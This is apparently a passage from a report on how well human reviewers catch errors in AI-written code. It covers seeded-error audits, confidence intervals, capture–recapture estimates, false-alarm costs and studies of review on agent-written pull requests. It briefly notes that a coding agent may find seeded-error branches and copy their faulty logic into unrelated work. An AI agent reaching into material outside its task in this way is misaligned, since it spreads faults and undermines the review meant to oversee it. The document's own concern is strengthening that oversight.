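Several of these remedies catch more errors partly by making people readier to reject. The table of results from the meal experiment hides a possible cost of this. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 percent:

(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67

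Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. These figures are rough, and the loss could be due to chance. But if they held in a queue where the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, people would make about 13 more mistakes when the AI was right for every mistake they avoided when it was wrong.

Rejecting sound code delays it and uses up the author's time. If the invented reviewer whose hit rate fell from 84 percent in March to 50 percent in September returned to the March standard, they would catch seven more errors in 1,000 changes but wrongly reject 134 more sound ones. If each wrong rejection takes half an hour, the team spends 67 hours, or nearly ten hours per extra error caught. That is well worth it for a password-reset fault that takes 200 hours to fix, but roughly break-even for a help-page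 fault that takes ten.

In security, wrongly rejecting an AI's action can also leave an infected laptop on the network. The aim is to get reviewers to reject more faulty outputs without rejecting many more sound ones, and giving them new evidence does this better than making them generally suspicious. Experiments in which the AI's advice is always right or always wrong can't test this balance, because reviewers could do best by simply accepting or rejecting everything.

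### A short routine

A team could start by using the routine below in its high-risk tier. The first three steps are for every review, and the others are weekly. No controlled trial has tested any of these steps on AI-written code in a working team, so the last column shows how closely the evidence for each one matches that setting.

| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Before opening the AI's summary or comments, write what would show the output is wrong | Tested on AI advice about meals and writing plans, with mixed results |
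| Look for that evidence, using a case the AI did not choose | Suggested by how people missed silent defects in AI-written code, but not tested as a remedy |
| Record the result and the reason for approving, or choose "can't tell" | Untested; payments for accuracy helped a little with wrong AI advice |
| Add varied, realistic seeded errors, and reveal each one soon after the decision | Borrowed from visual search |
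| Save routine successes for a periodic summary | Borrowed from visual search, with very thin evidence on summaries |
| Give a second reader with different knowledge the riskiest changes | Borrowed from visual search, where double reading had mixed results |
| Do a little work each week without AI | Argument from industrial automation, untested on AI review |
| Count wrong rejections and delays along with errors caught | A precaution, since several remedies raised false alarms in visual search |

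## Measuring whether review catches errors

A team that adopts this routine still has to find out whether it works on the team's own changes. Most teams can't tell from the figures they already collect, such as the approval rate. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 AI-written changes and approve 970, an approval rate of 97 percent. In the first team, the agent got 30 changes wrong and the reviewers rejected all 30, a detection rate of 100 percent. In the second, the agent got 120 wrong and the reviewers rejected only 30 of them, a detection rate of 25 percent.

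Comment counts are no better as a measure, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to write about sound code, and someone who leaves twelve comments about variable names may still have missed the old reset links. Confidence doesn't tell us much either. People in the silent-defect experiment were almost as sure of their code when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it.

A large study of GitHub reviewers had this problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same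 projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, which is much the same as automation complacency. They reason that people who had merely learned to trust a better agent would have kept inspecting its code just as closely. But they measured comments rather than how closely people inspected the code, and even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. They did not measure the code's quality, as they acknowledge, so their data fit both explanations.

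One suggestion is to have a second person inspect long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This is a reasonable way to choose what to audit, but a long run is weak evidence of careless review. If 2 percent of changes are faulty, even a perfect reviewer has about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of approving 50 in a row.

### Who reviews AI-written pull requests

Field data can at least show whether anyone recorded a review of a change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them.

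That figure depends heavily on which projects are counted. In projects where the researchers also had human-written pull requests to compare, 29 percent of the AI-written pull requests and 35 percent of the human-written ones had no recorded review. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves 23,980 AI-written pull requests, of which 74 percent had no recorded review. Some of the remaining projects may have only one active developer, with nobody else to review the code.

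Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged changes and found that AI-written code received less review, and that the review was less independent. About half of the agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38 percent of the human-written ones. The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of code gets more review mostly because they counted different things.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
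|---|---|---|
| **Duma and colleagues, same projects** | | |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| **Agarwal and colleagues, average project** | | |
| No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Someone else took part | 25.4% | 48.0% |

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed even if only an AI system had commented. Excluding those cases, people took part in almost the same share of AI-written and human-written pull requests. But taking part included steering the agent, which made up 26 percent of human comments on AI-written pull requests and under 2 percent of those on human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues also found the gap in independence described earlier. So people take part in reviews of AI-written code about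 as often as in reviews of human-written code, but less often as independent reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in projects that merged some changes without review, 69 percent of agent-written test changes skipped review, compared with only 25 percent of agent-written bug fixes. These projects seem to be informally sorting changes by risk. Leaving tests unreviewed is a poor choice if the team then treats them as evidence that the agent's other code works.

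These figures exclude reviews that left no record. A maintainer may study a change carefully, test it and merge it without comment, and Duma and colleagues would have to count that pull request as unreviewed. They warn that the lack of a record doesn't prove that there was no oversight. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 77,949 merged pull requests, reports that 62 percent of approvals contained no text. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers about a change before they approve it, so it has a financial interest in treating silent approvals as a problem.

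Timestamps reveal only the most obvious rubber-stamping. Reviewsaur found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change. This method would miss a reviewer who leaves a pull request open for an hour and then approves it without reading it.

### What developers report

Surveys can cover code reading that leaves no record, but companies that sell checking tools run or sponsor many of them. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 48 percent of 1,149 developers completely agreed that they always check AI-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Another 27 percent somewhat agreed, and 14 percent disagreed. Sonar (2026) shortened this to "Only 48% Verify It" in the title of its press release, and ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported that nearly half of developers don't check. Neither claim follows from the answers,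 because a developer who checks nine changes in ten might choose "somewhat agree". The question was also about checking one's own work, so it doesn't measure independent review.

The same caution applies to the company's best-known figure, that 96 percent of developers don't fully trust AI-written code. That 96 percent includes everyone who did not completely agree that they trust the code to be functionally correct.

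TestMu AI, which sells a software testing platform, states its main finding in the title of *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). A single such merge could put a team in the 81 percent, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a third survey, sponsored by CodeRabbit, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58 percent said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

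The 82 percent is hard to reconcile with the GitHub data. The gap probably comes partly from companies reviewing more than open-source projects do, partly from reviewers reading code without leaving a record, and partly from respondents overstating their review habits. Neither source shows how many errors the reviewers caught. Only 22 percent of the respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, while 30 percent said it tracks how much AI processing it uses.

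### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Seeded errors, described earlier as practice for reviewers, are also the most direct way to measure reviewers' detection rate. Suppose the shop plants one error in each of 30 changes in its review queue over three months, and reviewers reject 21 of those changes because of the planted error. The detection rate is 21/30, or 70 percent. Rejecting a seeded change for its untidy layout doesn't count, because the reviewer hasn't found the error.

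Thirty errors is a small sample, and another thirty might have given a different result. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such audits. One common formula is:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. For the shop:

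(0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128 = 0.52 to 0.83

The reviewers' true rate could therefore plausibly be from 52 to 83 percent. If they catch only 17 of 30 in the next three months, the shop shouldn't conclude that they have gotten worse, because a drop of four could easily be chance. Planting 120 errors and finding 84 would narrow the interval to about 61 to 77 percent but take four times the effort.

The shop can also use the result to estimate how many real errors escaped. If reviewers caught 28 real errors in the same three months, and those were 70 percent of the total, there were about 40 real errors, of which about 12 escaped. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70 percent, the number that escaped ranges from about 6 to about 26.

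This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Seeded errors are usually easier to find, because the person planting them has to think of them first. Suppose 15 of the 30 were visible mistakes, such as a reversed comparison, and 15 were missing cases like the old reset links. Reviewers might catch 14 of the visible mistakes and seven of the missing cases. The overall rate would be 70 percent, but the rate for the missing cases, which matter most, would be only 47 percent. With only 15 missing cases, the interval for that rate runs from about 25 to 70 percent.

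The best defects to plant as tests are past ones that reached release, because they have already passed review once. The reviewer who approved the original change should get a different defect. Test changes should also come from the agent's usual account, with descriptions in its usual style and at the usual pace, because reviewers who can recognise a test will read it more carefully than a normal change.

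### Keeping seeded errors out of production

The shop must assume that reviewers will approve some of the seeded errors, since the point of the audit is to find out how many. The following precautions don't depend on a reviewer noticing anything:

1. Someone outside the review rota plants the errors and keeps a private list of them. A second person confirms that each one is really an error and that it passes the automated checks.
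2. Each seeded change sits on its own branch, which has no route to production. The release system refuses every version whose hash is on the private list, whatever approvals it has.
3. Each error also has a hidden test that detects it, and the release system runs these tests on everything it releases. Copying the faulty lines into another change would produce a new hash, so the block on hashes alone would miss them.
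4. As soon as the reviewer decides, the system closes the change and tells the reviewer about the error. It closes any seeded change that nobody has reviewed within a few days.
5. At the end of the audit, the person with the list accounts for every seed and searches the main code for leftovers.

The third precaution matters more with coding agents than it did with people. An agent searching for examples may find the seeded branch and copy its logic into unrelated work, so it is worth denying agents access to these branches as well.

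The shop should test the release block with a harmless marked change before planting a real fault. It should also avoid planting faults in urgent repairs, where wasting half an hour could do harm.

A SOC can test its analysts on closed cases whose cause is known. It replays the old alert with a wrong AI verdict attached, much as Bono did in the phishing trial, and disconnects the response buttons so that approving an isolation doesn't affect a real machine. Nobody should attach a false "harmless" verdict to a live alert, because the analyst might dismiss a real attack.

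### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Seeding measures how people handle errors that somebody invented or remembered. To estimate the number of real defects, two people can review the same code separately and compare their lists. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish and see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

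Suppose Asha finds 20 defects, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Asha's 20, which suggests that he finds about half of all defects. If his 15 are half of the total, the total is about 30:

estimated total = (Asha's finds × Ben's finds) / finds in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about five remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval for the total from 25, the number already found, to about 36, so between zero and about 11 defects could remain.

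The method assumes that one reviewer's chance of missing a defect doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer missed it. In practice some defects are hard for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 30 defects, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 15 easy ones and a 20 percent chance of finding each of 15 hard ones. On average each reviewer finds 15 defects, about 10 of which the other also finds, so together they find about 20. The formula estimates a total of 22, which implies that about two remain, when the actual number is about ten, nearly all of them hard.

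The estimate does not count defects that neither reviewer could recognise. If Asha and Ben both joined the shop after it changed its database, both may be unaware that old links lack an expiry time. Ten more defects of that kind would not change either list or the estimate of 30.

Song's comparison of two AI reviewers, described earlier, shows how far off the formula's estimate can be. Of 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Together the reviewers found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that they missed about 17, when they actually missed 65.

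The estimate can also be too high. If Asha looks only for security flaws and Ben only for slow database queries, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will give a large number of undiscovered defects. Both should look for the same kinds of defect, work without seeing each other's comments, and count only confirmed defects. A high estimate then probably means that the code needs more work, but a low one may only mean that both reviewers missed the same defects.

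### Tracing escaped defects

Escaped defects are the errors a team most wants to prevent, and nobody has to invent or plant them. When one turns up, the team finds the change that introduced it and opens the record of that change's review.

Researchers often trace bugs automatically by starting from a bug fix and looking up which earlier change last touched the lines it altered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* used merged pull requests to compare how often 2,275 AI-written ones and the same number of human-written ones had introduced bugs. The AI-written ones had done so about as often or less often, and most of the differences could be due to chance. This is encouraging about the merged code, but the result reflects both the agents' work and the review, so it can't show how much the reviewers contributed.

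Automatic tracing also works poorly when the original mistake was an omission. If the shop fixes its reset links by adding an expiry time to the old ones in the database, the fix alters no line of the faulty change, so a person has to link the two.

Suppose reviewers caught 32 faulty changes between January and March, and by June the team knows of eight others they missed. The apparent detection rate is 32/40, or 80 percent. By the following March, eight more have surfaced, and the rate for the same reviews has fallen to 32/48, or 67 percent. The true rate is probably lower still, because some faults never surface. The team should therefore compare groups of changes at the same age, because missed faults in newer changes have had less time to surface, which tends to make recent reviews look better than older ones.

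The review record is often more useful than the rate. For the old reset links, it might show that the reviewer spent six minutes on the change, tested a new link but not an old one, and had forty changes to review that week. The team can then check whether the approved version already contained the fault, whether the specification mentioned old links, and whether the change was in the right risk tier.

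Kerner reports that CodeRabbit tracks the defects each of its engineers introduces. If someone releases risky changes without asking for review, their changes go to a human reviewer until their record improves. These records need careful interpretation. An engineer who maintains the login code will probably have more serious defects on record than one who edits help pages, and the difference between two defects and five may be luck. If a bad record costs people their bonus, they will also have a reason to call a defect a new feature request.

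A SOC's escaped defects are attacks that someone approved as harmless. These attacks may stay hidden for months, but the blind checks of randomly chosen alerts described earlier can find some of them sooner.

### Counting false alarms and time

Reviewers can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more changes. The audit should therefore also include changes the team is confident are sound, such as corrected versions of those seeded with errors. Suppose reviewers catch 21 of 30 seeded errors and wrongly reject five of 100 sound changes. Their manager then tells them to be stricter, and in the next audit they catch 25 of 30 errors but reject 25 of 100 sound changes.

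| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 83% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 25% |
| d′ | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty | 14 | 17 |
| Sound changes rejected, of 980 | 49 | 245 |

The improvement in detection could be due to chance, but the rise in false alarms almost certainly isn't. If each wrong rejection takes up half an hour, the stricter policy adds about 98 hours of work and catches roughly three more errors. The fall in d′ suggests that reviewers have become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones, perhaps because they now reject whatever looks unfamiliar.

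In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which changes are sound. A team can estimate how many of its rejections were false alarms by having someone else judge whether the objections in a sample of rejected changes were right.

The team also needs to record how long people spend reviewing, separately from how long changes wait. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. The pull requests may have spent most of that time in a queue, so the rise doesn't show that people read more closely. Asking reviewers to note how many minutes they spend on a sample of changes is crude but better than guessing from timestamps.

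### Acting on the results

Poor detection justifies adding staff only if the reviewers lack time. The shop can check this by comparing how many seeded errors they catch on busy and quiet days. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 when they have fewer than 200 lines to read that day, and 9 of 20 when they have more, the shop needs more reviewers or fewer changes. If they catch 9 of 20 on quiet days too, another reviewer with the same background will probably miss the same errors. The shop should look for someone who knows the old database, or write a test for the cases that people keep missing.

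One serious error in the low-risk tier is enough to move that kind of change to a higher tier. Moving a kind of change down takes much more evidence. If a careful check of 100 randomly chosen changes finds no serious errors, the true share could be as high as about 3 percent, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. For 2,000 help-page edits a year, that could mean 60 edits with serious errors, which the shop might accept, but it shouldn't accept the same uncertainty for changes to payments.

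Review can save more time than it takes and still let too many faults through. Suppose 50 login changes reach the shop's reviewers each year, five of them faulty, and a seeded audit of this tier gives the same 70 percent catch rate as before. Review then stops about 3.5 of the five and lets 1.5 through, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. If each fault takes 200 hours to fix, 50 hours of reading saves about 700 hours of repair, so the shop should keep reviewing. But if it can tolerate only one login fault every two years, even 0.8 a year is too many, and it also needs another safeguard, such as better tests.

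In the worst case, reviewers reject faulty and sound changes equally often. If they reject six of 30 seeded errors and 20 of 100 sound changes, for example, both rates are 20 percent and d′ is zero. Approval is then no safeguard, and the shop should hold such changes back until it has a check that works. It should set these limits before the audit, because a manager who has already seen a detection rate of 55 percent can easily settle on 50 as the target.
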